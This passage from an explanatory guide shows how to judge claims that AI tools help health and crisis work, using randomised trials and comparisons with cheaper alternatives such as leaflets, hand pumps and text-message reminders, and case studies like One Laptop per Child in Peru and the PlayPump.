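# Checking AI-for-good claims against low-tech alternatives in health and crisis work

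## What an AI-for-good claim says and what it must be compared with

An AI-for-good claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) tool will improve health, safety or welfare for people in need. Companies make these claims when selling software to health ministries, charities make them in grant applications, and governments make them when announcing national plans. The tools range from chatbots that answer questions about vaccines to programs that read chest X-rays or forecast floods. People who fund or approve these tools usually have to judge the claims with little evidence, and the evidence they have is often about something other than what was claimed.

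The World Bank (2026), which lends to the governments of poorer countries, made a very large claim of this kind on 4 August 2026. It announced that AI could let developing countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century", provided that their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poor countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, and that training more can take generations, while software with some of the same expertise could reach people much sooner. This argument is about the supply of expertise, and the decade and the century are closer to a figure of speech than to an estimate. The report concedes that definitive evidence of AI improving services at scale "is hard to find".

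Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had already asked for that evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published an interview with her ahead of the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Birhane said that governments were adopting AI on the strength of "potentials and promises", many of them from companies with a stake in selling it, and that summits spent very little time on whether there was sound evidence of benefit. She also holds that hunger, gender violence and poor access to schooling are political problems that no tool can solve, and she would drop the phrase "AI for good" altogether. AI could still have narrower benefits under this view. For example, a program that reads X-rays may find tuberculosis, and whether it does can be checked. Birhane and the World Bank agree that such checks are needed,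 but the bank urges optimism and speed in the meantime, while Birhane wants governments to demand the evidence first.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI tools improve frontline health care in low-resource settings. The World Bank describes a March 2026 search of more than 280,000 scientific papers that found 9,762 studies of AI in health. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured whether the tool caused any change in patients' health or in the quality, quantity or cost of care. Most claims therefore now rest on weaker evidence, such as exam scores, usage figures or results from richer countries, though the shortage of studies doesn't prove that the tools fail.

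### The parts of a claim

A claim can be checked once it states who will benefit from which tool, what outcome will improve and by how much, what the tool is compared with, what it costs, and who is vouching for the claim. Many claims leave out most of this. In its August announcement, the World Bank wrote that AI tools "can make it easier for doctors to diagnose patients". Nobody could show this to be false, because a single doctor saving a minute would make it true. The table below uses illustrative figures to restate it as a checkable claim about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes.

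| Part | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Patients" | Adults with diabetes who attend 40 district clinics |
| Tool | "AI tools" | One named version of a program that grades photographs of the retina, with a nurse at the camera |
| Outcome | Diagnosis becomes "easier" | Serious loss of sight within two years |
| Size of change | None | A fall from 6 patients in 100 to 4 in 100 |
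| Comparator | None | Similar clinics where a trained technician grades the photographs on the same day |
| Cost | None | The same yearly budget per clinic in both groups, with cameras, licences and repairs included |
| Who says so | A lender that promotes AI adoption | The maker predicts the result and an outside university measures it |

Published results often fill in only some of the rows. AI screening in Bangladeshi clinics raised the number of patients screened for retinopathy each day by 39.5 per cent, according to the World Bank. That figure counts screenings, but a patient keeps her sight only if the program grades her photograph correctly, a hospital can treat her, and she gets there. In Rwanda, AI grading made patients 30.1 per cent more likely to follow up a referral than human grading that came back late. The delay may explain the difference, in which case human graders who answered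 the same day would have done just as well, if Rwanda could find enough of them.

The size of a change is easy to inflate. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026) reviews how sellers present results to employers and insurers. In one example, a diabetes app lowers a measure of long-term blood sugar from 8.0 to 7.8 per cent, and a rival app lowers it from 8.0 to 7.9. The first seller can advertise an improvement 100 per cent greater than the rival's, although the difference is a tenth of a percentage point. Asking for the absolute figures avoids this problem. The words "as much as" also call for caution. The World Bank credits AI weather forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana with savings of as much as $560 per farmer, but this is the top of a range, and the average saving is not given.

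### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI tool. Nobody can observe it, because the same patient cannot both use a tool and go without it. Evaluators therefore compare the tool with a substitute, called the comparator. The comparator may be no help at all, usual care (the service people get now, with its faults), or a low-tech alternative, which is a simpler way to reach the same goal, such as a text message, a paper checklist or an extra nurse.

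Suppose 100 people with a chest infection start using an AI advice app. Two weeks later 74 have recovered, and the seller reports that 74 per cent of users got better. But many such infections clear up by themselves, and 70 of 100 similar patients in usual care also recover. A third group of 100 receives a printed advice sheet that costs much less than the app, and 76 of them recover.

| Comparison | Sum | Apparent effect per 100 patients |
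|---|---|---|
| App users, before and after | 74 − 0 | 74 recoveries |
| App against usual care | 74 − 70 | 4 more recoveries |
| App against the printed sheet | 74 − 76 | 2 fewer recoveries |

All three results come from the same patients, and only the choice of comparison differs.

Before-and-after figures mislead even more when a programme picks people because they are at their worst. Langer and colleagues describe a seller that enrols patients who had a heart attack in the previous year and then shows that their medical costs have fallen. The costs would have fallen anyway, because the hospital stay and the operation were already over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where an extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of personalised care for patients with problems in several parts of their lives, includes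 a control period of two to eight months before the new care begins, to measure how far the use of care drops by itself.

### Process measures, outcomes and pilots

A process measure records what staff or users do, such as how many people open an app or how complete a clinician's notes are. An outcome is what happens to people, such as recovery, death or income. AI tools produce a lot of process data at almost no cost, which is one reason so many claims rest on it. Process measures can vary widely depending on what is counted. Langer and colleagues give the example of a diabetes programme with 960 people on its list. The seller tries to contact 900 of them and reaches 300. Of those, 200 sign up, 100 complete an assessment and 50 use the seller's tools. "Engagement" is then 94 per cent or 5 per cent, depending on which step the seller counts.

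Even an accurate process measure can improve while patients stay as ill as before. Researchers have met this problem in trials of AI Consult, a system that advises clinicians in Kenya. The World Bank gives a hypothetical case of a chatbot that correctly identifies high-risk pregnancies in a district where the women have no transport to a clinic, so their pregnancies go no better. Process measures are still useful because they are quick to collect and show which step is failing. For example, if nurses never open the program, evaluators can tell that it isn't helping without waiting two years for data on blindness.

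A pilot, a small and time-limited trial run, serves much the same purpose. One retinal screening tool rejected more than 20 per cent of the photographs that nurses took, because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training images. In a Rwandan study of whether AI could make referral decisions from recorded consultations, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. It is useful to find such faults before buying a tool, but a pilot cannot show benefit without a comparator. Pilots also often run in the better clinics with the developer's engineers on call, and few ministries can maintain those conditions across a country.

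### Why chance should decide who gets the tool

The simplest comparison group is the people who chose not to use the tool, but it is usually a bad one. Langer and colleagues give the example of an app for muscle and joint injuries. Athletic patients are keener to use it and may recover better regardless. A randomised trial removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, illness, motivation and everything nobody measured, so any later difference beyond what luck would produce is due to the tool. Where staff might apply what they learn from the tool to other patients, researchers use a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole clinics, or all of a clinician's patients, together.

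J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) argues for randomised trials of AI tools because engagement and technical data alone cannot show whether a tool improves health or income. It adds that trials can also reveal who is left out. J-PAL is a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, so it has an interest in the method, but the reasoning holds without its authority. The playbook also recommends using trials to compare AI with non-AI alternatives, which few developers have much reason to do.

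One reason is the size of the trial needed. In the chest infection example, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, distinguishing 74 recoveries in 100 from 70 takes about 2,000 patients in each group. Distinguishing 74 from 76 takes more than 7,000. The better the alternative, the smaller the gap tends to be and the more the trial costs, so a developer with a limited budget will be drawn to a weak comparator. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because even a flawless trial against no intervention shows only that the tool is better than no intervention.

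The World Bank also acknowledges that an AI model may have changed by the time a trial's results arrive. Evaluators can test one fixed version and accept that the results will become outdated, or let the tool improve during the trial and track its performance alongside the results.

### Better than nothing, no better than a leaflet

An AI tool can be better than no help and still be the wrong thing to buy, because something cheaper works as well or better. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a trial of 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The parents either knew their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or were unsure. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four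 groups. One group saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of government health material. The other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and write. One version wrote at its usual length and the other gave short, conversational replies. Both received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating so that they could address it.

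Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. The researchers measured each effect as the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Compared with no message, the usual chatbot raised intentions by 0.48 on this scale and the conversational one by 0.33. That comparison alone would have supported a confident claim for the chatbots, but the government text raised intentions by 0.53. After 45 days only the text still had an effect, a modest 0.17, and none of the three had increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination.

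The result has limitations. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, and the trial recruited somewhat fewer people than planned, which makes the 45-day figures less certain. Parents had to stay on the page for three minutes, while many real leaflets are thrown away unread. The model dates from November 2024 and is now well behind the best. Sehgal and colleagues also cite two more favourable trials. In an American one, a chatbot beat an official brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and gave their answers in the same sitting. In a Chinese one, parents with two weeks' access to a chatbot were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine. This is the most encouraging of the three findings because it concerns vaccination itself, but the comparison group received no intervention, so the trial can't show whether two weeks of text message reminders would have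 done the same.

The pattern also appears outside chatbots. In Bangladesh, researchers compared ways of finding the poorest 21 per cent of people for a cash programme. A machine-learning model that used mobile phone records found 32 per cent of them, while a lottery would have found 21 per cent. A survey in which interviewers listed each household's possessions found 52 per cent. The phone method saves the cost of visiting every home, and that money could go to recipients, so the choice depends on cost as well as accuracy. Even so, the World Bank concluded that the model would have to become more accurate to justify its use.

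### Why AI might differ from earlier technology

There are fair reasons to think AI could do better than One Laptop per Child and other projects whose confident promises sceptics remember. A laptop delivers material that someone else has to teach, whereas an AI tool can respond to its user. It can do so by text message or voice call on a basic phone, and increasingly in local languages. Once the tool exists, adding a user may cost very little. The World Bank puts the cost of Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message in Ghana, at about $5 per student. AI also spreads fast. Steam power took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

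Each of these points has a limit, and most of the limits appear in the World Bank's own figures. By April 2025 only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, against nearly 25 per cent in rich countries. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries in its survey named weak support for local languages as an important barrier. LLM-based assistants remain expensive to run at scale, and their makers currently sell them below cost.

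The shortage of specialists is the strongest reason, because it directly affects what AI should be compared with. Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists between them, so hiring another one may not be possible at any price. How much this favours AI depends on what a clinic would otherwise do. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a government assessment found that AI read chest X-rays for tuberculosis more accurately and cheaply than radiologists did. At health camps in Nigeria, the alternative was to ask people about their symptoms. Adding AI-read X-rays found only eight more cases and significantly raised the cost of screening, although X-rays can also detect infected people who have no symptoms.

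## What earlier technology pilots in poor countries achieved

One Laptop per Child is unusually well documented for a project of its kind. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced it in 2005 to give children in poor regions a "$100 laptop". About 40 countries joined, but governments paid about $200 per machine. Peru bought the most, 902,000, so the hardware alone cost roughly $180 million. Its government also randomly chose which of several hundred rural schools would join, which made a randomised trial possible.

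### Ten years of laptops in rural Peru

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), a study of 318 schools, found that pupils in the laptop schools did no better in maths or language after 15 months. Supporters could fairly answer that teachers need longer to learn to use a new tool. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility by following a separate group of 531 schools. These were small public schools in the poorest districts, where pupils of different grades share a teacher, and fewer than half had piped water. Of these schools, 296 were randomly assigned to the laptop group and 235 to the comparison group.

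By the end of 2009, the laptop schools had about one laptop per pupil. Each laptop came with about 200 e-books and 39 programs but no internet access. Teachers were supposed to attend a 40-hour course. The researchers used national exams, school censuses and enrolment records up to 2019 to follow pupils from primary school towards university. In 2013 they also surveyed and tested teachers and older pupils in 140 of the schools.

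| Outcome | Comparison schools | Estimated effect of laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Second-grade maths score | – | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Second-grade reading score | – | −0.06 standard deviations |
| Eighth-grade maths score | – | +0.03 standard deviations |
| Eighth-grade reading score | – | −0.01 standard deviations |
| Moved up a grade each year | 86.9% | −1.0 percentage point |
| Finished primary school on time | 69.6% | −2.2 points |
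| Finished primary school at all | 95.7% | −0.2 points |
| Finished secondary school on time | 66.4% | −3.1 points |
| Entered university on time | 6.0% | −1.1 points |

A standard deviation is the typical spread of pupils' scores. All four exam results are close enough to zero to be explained by chance. The second-grade results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in maths or 0.03 in reading. Another study of Peruvian schools linked internet access to gains of 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years, though without random assignment.

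The trial has some weaknesses. The government began sending laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. But the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in laptops was wider. The share of schools giving the second-grade exam also fell to 39 per cent by 2016, though equally in both groups.

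Pupils in the laptop schools learned to use the machines, scoring 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test of operating them. Their gain on ordinary computers was smaller and less certain, at 0.17 standard deviations, and they showed no clear gain in internet skills or in an overall measure of cognitive skills. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to have used a computer for entertainment at school in the previous week.

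Teachers gained even less. About 63 per cent of teachers in the laptop schools reported training on the laptops, compared with 28 per cent in the comparison schools, yet they did no better on tests of using the laptop, an ordinary computer or the internet. They reported using computers in class for 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the comparison schools, who reported 3.7 hours, but this difference may be due to chance.

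Ann Mei Chang, a former head of innovation at the US aid agency USAID, blames the project's failure partly on its neglect of teacher training. That is too strong for Peru, which had a training course that Chang's essay, *Unleashing Meaningful Breakthroughs*, does not discuss.

Most teachers there received some training, but it did not measurably improve their skills. Cueto and colleagues conclude that schools needed more help with using laptops in lessons. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no group of schools received laptops with better support. The trial also did not compare laptops with another use of the money. A $200 laptop cost roughly two-fifths of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year, and the comparison schools received nothing of equal value.

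### How the findings changed between versions

The 2024 working paper and the 2025 journal article give different impressions of whether the laptops did harm. The Inter-American Development Bank's abstract for *Laptops in the Long-Run* reported "negative and significant effects on completing primary and secondary education on time". The paper itself was more cautious. It examined 13 measures of pupils' achievement and progress, and because a few of that many tests may look significant by luck, it also reported q-values, which correct for the number of tests. The q-value for finishing school on time was 0.134. A reader who accepted every result at least that strong should expect about 13 per cent of them to be false alarms, whereas researchers usually tolerate 5 or at most 10 per cent.

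*Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers, reported the falls of 2.2 and 3.1 points without mentioning the correction. Two months later, the researchers' summary for VoxDev, *One Laptop per Child* (2025), combined all the exams into one measure and all the school records into another, average years of schooling. The estimated effects on both were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

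The published article, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects on completing primary or secondary school. It still reports "some evidence" that fewer pupils moved up a grade each year, but this result is only just significant at the 10 per cent level after correction. The estimates hardly changed. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), the fall in the share of pupils finishing primary school on time is 2.1 points instead of 2.2, and the authors now say that it may be zero. There is therefore strong evidence against a worthwhile gain in learning but only weak evidence of harm.

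### The PlayPump and the hand pump

The PlayPump is a merry-go-round that pumps water into a 2,500-litre tank on a tower as children spin it. Advertisements on the tank are supposed to pay for repairs. The rapper Jay-Z held a benefit concert for the pumps, and their inventor, Trevor Field, told a reporter that the roundabout was "going to change the world", according to The World (2013). In 2006 US government agencies and private foundations announced $16.4 million to install more of them. The charity PlayPumps International planned 4,000 pumps by 2010, serving up to 10 million people.

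Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on this plan, which implied 2,500 people per pump. If each person needed just 10 litres a day, children would have to pump 25,000 litres a day, which would take about 18 hours at the advertised maximum of 1,400 litres an hour. People in Mozambique reported that filling the 2,500-litre tank took about four hours of continuous pumping. At that rate, a day's water would take 40 hours.

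The obvious comparison for the PlayPump was the hand pump, which many villages already had. UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) drew on site visits and interviews in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia. A PlayPump cost about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier, and water specialists told UNICEF that this money would have paid for several wells or boreholes with hand pumps. WaterAid later put the number at four hand pumps, according to Press Portal's *FLUID OR FROZEN Zimbabwe Bush Pump and the PlayPump*. Installers mostly replaced existing pumps instead of equipping new boreholes, so without a PlayPump many villages would have had a hand pump, perhaps after a repair. A photograph of children playing beside a full tank could not show whether the village was better off than it would have been with that hand pump.

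At 63 per cent of the Zambian sites that UNICEF visited, people said that nobody had consulted them properly about the PlayPump and that they preferred their old hand pump. All the women UNICEF interviewed there disliked operating the PlayPump, and in one community adults paid children to "play" on it. A quarter of the pumps needed some repair. The sample was probably very small, since UNICEF's figures for Zambia (25, 38, 63 and 75 per cent) are what a sample of eight sites would produce.

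UNICEF also found that the PlayPump was sturdier than common hand pumps and carried little risk of contaminating the water, and about 60 per cent of the Mozambican communities said that repair teams came promptly. But it recommended installing the PlayPump only at schools and similar institutions, and normally only on boreholes that had never had a pump. Clarissa Brocklehurst, then UNICEF's head of water and sanitation, said in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Clarissa Brocklehurst* that the problem in villages was that several children can turn the wheel, but an adult on her own finds it difficult and undignified. According to Columbia University's Earth Institute (2010), dozens of PlayPumps in Mozambique stood idle by 2010, and many villages had their hand pumps back.

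Hand pumps fail too, and water engineers often debate how frequently, as Baumann and Furey note in *How Three Handpumps Revolutionised Rural Water Supplies* (2013). But there is evidence that people use them. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, funded 615 boreholes with hand pumps in Mozambique. MCC reports that 85.4 per cent of households in the communities served had used unprotected wells, and that 77.6 per cent later used safe sources. This change in where people fetch water does not by itself show that fewer fell ill.

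### Text messages for HIV treatment

Some simple uses of technology have shown benefits in randomised trials. People with HIV have to take antiretroviral drugs for life, with almost no breaks, and missed doses can let the virus recover and become resistant. Two trials in Kenya tested whether text messages to basic phones would help patients keep to their treatment.

Richard Lester and colleagues recruited 538 adults who were starting treatment at three clinics for *Effects of a Mobile Phone Short Message Service on Antiretroviral Treatment Adherence in Kenya* (2010). They randomly assigned 273 patients to receive a weekly text and 265 to usual care. The text read "Mambo?", Swahili for "How are you?", and patients had 48 hours to reply that they were well or had a problem. A health worker phoned anyone who reported a problem or did not reply.

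Over the following year, 62 per cent of the patients who received texts reported taking more than 95 per cent of their pills, compared with 50 per cent of those in usual care. Patients may exaggerate such reports, but blood tests also showed that the drugs had suppressed the virus in more of the text group (57 per cent) than the usual-care group (48 per cent). A clinic would therefore have to text about 11 patients for one more to have the virus under control. That number could plausibly be as low as 6 or higher than 200, so the true benefit could be very small. Each text cost about five US cents.

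In *Mobile Phone Technologies Improve Adherence to Antiretroviral Treatment in a Resource-Limited Setting*, Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 431 adults at a rural Kenyan clinic to receive no messages or one of four kinds of reminder: short daily, long daily, short weekly or long weekly. The reminders needed no reply. An electronic cap on the pill bottle recorded each opening.

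Over 48 weeks, 53 per cent of patients with weekly reminders took at least 90 per cent of their doses, against 40 per cent of patients without reminders. Weekly reminders also reduced the share of patients who went more than 48 hours without treatment, from 90 to 81 per cent. Daily reminders had no detectable effect, and adding words of encouragement did not help. The patients may have stopped noticing a daily text or found it intrusive. Bottle openings don't show whether patients' health improved, so the blood tests in the trial by Lester and colleagues are better evidence that patients benefited.

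Later trials were less encouraging. In *The Cameroon Mobile Phone SMS (CAMPS) Trial*, Lawrence Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2012) sent weekly motivational texts to half of 200 patients and found no significant improvement after six months, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit. In *Effect of Mobile Telephone Reminders on Treatment Outcome in HIV*, Anita Shet and colleagues (2014) reported a larger trial in southern India, where weekly automated calls and picture messages made no difference to treatment failure among 631 patients over two years.

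Mia van der Kop and colleagues (2018) tested the weekly "How are you?" text in Kenya again, this time to see whether it kept people in care during their first year. In *Effect of an Interactive Text-Messaging Service on Patient Retention*, 79 per cent of the text group were still in care after 12 months, against 81 per cent of the comparison group. The trial measured clinic attendance rather than pill-taking, so it doesn't contradict the 2010 result. But it shows that a message that helps with one problem may not help with another, even in the same country, and that a health ministry relying only on the two early trials would have expected too much.

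### Toyama's amplification theory

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who has worked on technology projects in India, offers a general explanation for such mixed results. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do, but cannot replace missing intent or ability. Suppose one clinic can treat 10 patients a day properly and another only 2, and a tool doubles what each can do. They now treat 20 and 4, so the gap grows from 8 to 16. A clinic that can treat nobody gains nothing. If technology instead added 5 patients a day everywhere, the weakest clinic would gain the most in proportion. Toyama thinks many donors wrongly assume something like this.

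He describes three ways in which technology favours people who are already better off. One is unequal access. Governments and charities set up telecentres, public rooms with internet-connected computers, to reach poor villagers in India. Operators tended to put them in the busy upper-caste part of the village, where lower-caste people were often unwelcome. Fees also kept some people out.

People also differ in capacity, meaning their education, skills and connections. Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more. Similarly, telecentre operators with a talent for marketing did better than others, and most centres could not cover running costs of more than $100 a month.

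The remaining difference is motivation. When a village gets a computer, young men mostly use it for games and films, and few people choose accounting lessons. Toyama does not blame them, since well-paid office workers also want entertainment after work. The same thing happened with television on a larger scale. In 1964 the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped television would transform schooling and farming in poor countries, but broadcasters and viewers mostly chose entertainment.

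The Peruvian trial fits Toyama's theory fairly well. The programme nearly removed the difference in access within the laptop schools, but teachers did not become more skilled and pupils used the machines more for entertainment. This extra use was concentrated among poorer households. Delays in finishing primary school, which may be due to chance, were somewhat larger for children whose carers had less education.

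The Kenyan clinics also fit Toyama's theory, because they already had drugs, staff and patients with a strong reason to take their pills. But the theory cannot explain why weekly reminders worked and daily ones did not. It also explains failures too easily, since after any disappointing trial someone can say that capacity or motivation must have been lacking. To make the theory testable, Toyama's followers would have to measure both before a trial starts and predict where the tool will work.

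AI is a new test of the theory because it may supply some of the expertise that a clinic lacks. Toyama applied his "Law of Amplification" to machine learning in a 2019 NeurIPS talk, *Lessons from ICTD*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has since drawn a similar lesson from a decade of AI pilots in low-resource settings. According to its *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, "the breakthrough was rarely the algorithm", and success depended more on data, infrastructure and trust. This is a funder's assessment of its own projects, without comparison groups. It supports Toyama's view that institutions matter, but it can't show how much of a missing skill AI can replace.

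### Can a few successes pay for many failures?

A reply to Toyama in the magazine Boston Review argues that projects should be judged by their successes rather than their success rate ("hits and runs rather than the batting average"). Most projects fail in Silicon Valley too, it says, but one iPhone makes up for several failed gadgets. The reply adds that people often discover what a technology is good for only by using it. For example, the companies that brought mobile phones to Africa probably did not foresee that farmers would use them to compare market prices.

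The arithmetic behind this argument is sound. If a donor spends $1 million on each of ten pilots, and nine achieve nothing but the tenth brings benefits worth $30 million, the benefits exceed the total spending. Mobile phones are a convincing example of such a success. The world had more than 5 billion active accounts by 2010, and the Kenyan researchers could run their trials cheaply because so many patients already had access to a phone.

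But the donor gains only if failures stay small and someone notices them. Peru began distributing laptops nationally in 2008, before its trials had produced any results. PlayPumps International planned 4,000 pumps when it had installed about 900, almost all of them in South Africa. Shoppers can refuse a bad gadget and leave the manufacturer with the loss, but Zambian villagers had no such choice, and some lost a hand pump they preferred. The argument therefore works best for small pilots that leave the existing service in place, and much less well for national programmes.

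Another question in the reply is what else has to be in place before a technology can solve a problem. Price information helps a farmer who already has water, fertile soil and a safe road to market. Asking this question distinguishes the cases better than general optimism or pessimism about technology. The Kenyan text messages addressed missed pills among patients whose clinics could already treat HIV. Peruvian pupils needed better teaching, and the laptops changed lessons very little. Zambian villages needed a reliable pump that adults could work, and many already had a pump close to that.

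Results from other school technology support the same conclusion. VoxDev lists gains in India and Chile, no effect in Kenya and Peru, and harm in India and Romania. Cueto and colleagues note that the better results tend to come from specific learning programs, especially in after-school classes that add teaching time. Some of that gain may come from the extra teaching, which a school could provide without computers.

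A tool can pass this test and still fail for lack of money. The charity CARE texted weather forecasts to ethnic minority farmers in Vietnam. Chang reports that crop yields rose significantly in the first year compared with a control site. But the service cost far more than anyone would pay, and it closed when the grant ran out.

### The pilots that left no record

We can't tell from these cases how often technology pilots succeed, because nobody has a full list of pilots. Chang cites a 2018 survey of 43 widely publicised development projects that used blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin. The researchers found many press releases but no documented results. Uganda had so many overlapping mobile-health pilots that its government halted new ones in 2012. Most pilots end without a comparison group, and their staff leave when the funding ends.

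The pilots on record are not a representative sample. Researchers can run a randomised trial only where a government or clinic agrees to one, and places that agree may be better organised than most. Journals have tended to prefer positive results, which makes tools look better than they are. Journalists and critics prefer spectacular failures, such as a merry-go-round pump that doesn't deliver water, to dull projects that helped a little. Toyama's own evidence has weaknesses too, since he concedes that the many studies of telecentres were limited in rigour and scale. The success stories were no more reliable. Promoters of telecentres often told of an Indian farmer who saved more than $100 worth of okra after a video call with an expert, but they didn't say how many other farmers had called and lost their crop.

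A funder can partly correct for this by asking a developer to list every pilot it has run, including those it abandoned, with the dates and the outcome it had planned to measure. Two successful pilots are much weaker evidence if the company ran twenty than if it ran only those two.

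## Finding out what causes the problem

The Peruvian laptops did little about weak teaching, and many Zambian villages that received a PlayPump already had a pump. A funder can often spot a mismatch like this before buying anything, by finding out where people in need stop getting help and why. This takes five steps:

1. Write down the problem without naming a technology. "Our clinics lack AI decision support" describes a missing product. "Of every 1,000 children who fall ill, 784 don't get successful treatment" describes what happens to children, and it leaves open whether the answer is software, a delivery van or another nurse.
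2. List everything that has to happen between the need and the result. A parent has to bring the child to a clinic, a health worker has to make the right diagnosis, the clinic must have the medicine, and the child has to finish it.
3. Measure what share of people get through each step. Clinic records leave out children who never arrive, so this usually takes a household survey as well.
4. Ask staff and patients why the others don't get through.
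5. Work out how many more people would get a good result if the tool did its own step perfectly and every other step stayed the same.

Developers often end the list of steps too early, at the person who uses the tool. In a hypothetical example from the World Bank, a pregnancy chatbot failed because the women had no transport. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the aid evaluator IDinsight, adds that the hospital may have no room for the patients a midwife refers. A tool can also change the work of people who never use it. For example, teachers may put less effort into a topic because they think an AI tutor now covers it. IDinsight recommends checking these other steps before paying for a full trial, so that nobody blames the software for problems such as an overcrowded hospital.

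### Two districts with the same result

Two invented districts each have 1,000 sick children. Clinics in each district successfully treat 216 of them, but care breaks down for the other 784 at different stages in the two districts.

| Step | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fall ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reach a clinic | 600 | 600 |
| Get a correct diagnosis | 360 (60%) | 540 (90%) |
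| Find the medicine in stock | 270 (75%) | 270 (50%) |
| Complete the treatment | 216 (80%) | 216 (80%) |

Each percentage is a share of the children who got through the previous step. If every diagnosis in A were correct, the clinics would treat 600 × 100% × 75% × 80% = 360 children successfully, 144 more than now. In B, they would treat 600 × 100% × 50% × 80% = 240, only 24 more than now. The same calculation gives the gain from fixing any other step.

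| Improvement | Extra successes in A | Extra successes in B |
|---|---|---|
| Every sick child reaches a clinic | 144 | 144 |
| Every diagnosis is correct | 144 | 24 |
| The medicine is always in stock | 72 | 216 |
| Every child completes the treatment | 54 | 54 |

A perfect diagnostic tool would therefore do six times as much good in A as in B. If a company ran a sound trial in A and used the result to sell the tool in B, buyers there would get much less benefit than they expected. Toyama's amplification theory also predicts that the tool will do less good where the rest of the system is weak, but the calculation shows how much less.

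These figures are upper limits. A real tool that raised correct diagnoses in A from 60 to 75 per cent would add 54 successes instead of 144. But an upper limit can be enough to rule out a tool. If the software cost B $48,000 a year, each extra success would cost at least $2,000, however good the software was.

The calculation also assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. Whether that is true depends on why the losses occur. A quarter of the correctly diagnosed children in A find no medicine. If this is because deliveries come late and the shelves are empty one day in four, the estimate of 144 extra successes is reasonable. But if it is because the district buys only 270 courses of medicine a year, more correct diagnoses would leave more children competing for the same 270 courses, with no extra successes. The percentage is the same in both cases, so someone has to ask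 the pharmacist why the medicine runs out.

Improvements can also reinforce each other. Perfect diagnosis and full stock together would add 264 successes in either district, more than the sum of their separate gains.

### When health workers know the treatment but don't give it

The steps in the example leave out a common problem: a health worker may know the right treatment and still not give it. *The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care* (Hammer, Das and Mohpal, 2016) defines this gap as the difference between what health workers know and what they do. To measure what they know, an interviewer describes an invented patient and records what the health worker would ask and prescribe. To measure what they do, researchers send an actor who reports the same complaint, without telling the health worker when the actor will come or who it will be. If most health workers give the right answer to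 the interviewer but the wrong treatment to the actor, ignorance can't be the main cause of the wrong treatment.

For *Money for Nothing*, Das and Hammer (2007) interviewed doctors in Delhi and watched them at work a month later. The doctors did less for their patients than they knew they should. The gap was smaller in private practice, where patients paid for each service, so incentives seem to matter. People tend to work harder when someone is watching, so the true gap was probably wider. Studies using actors who posed as patients have since found very large gaps for tuberculosis. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that in China, the share of health workers who said in interviews that they would order a chest X-ray or sputum test was 47 percentage points higher than the share who ordered one for the actor. In Delhi the gap was 62 points.

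The clearest case is childhood diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar. Diarrhoea kills mainly by dehydration, and the standard treatment is oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap mixture of sugar and salts that the child drinks in water. For *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues interviewed 340 practitioners, 80 per cent of whom had no formal medical qualification. They then sent actors playing the father of a sick two-year-old to 178 of these practitioners.

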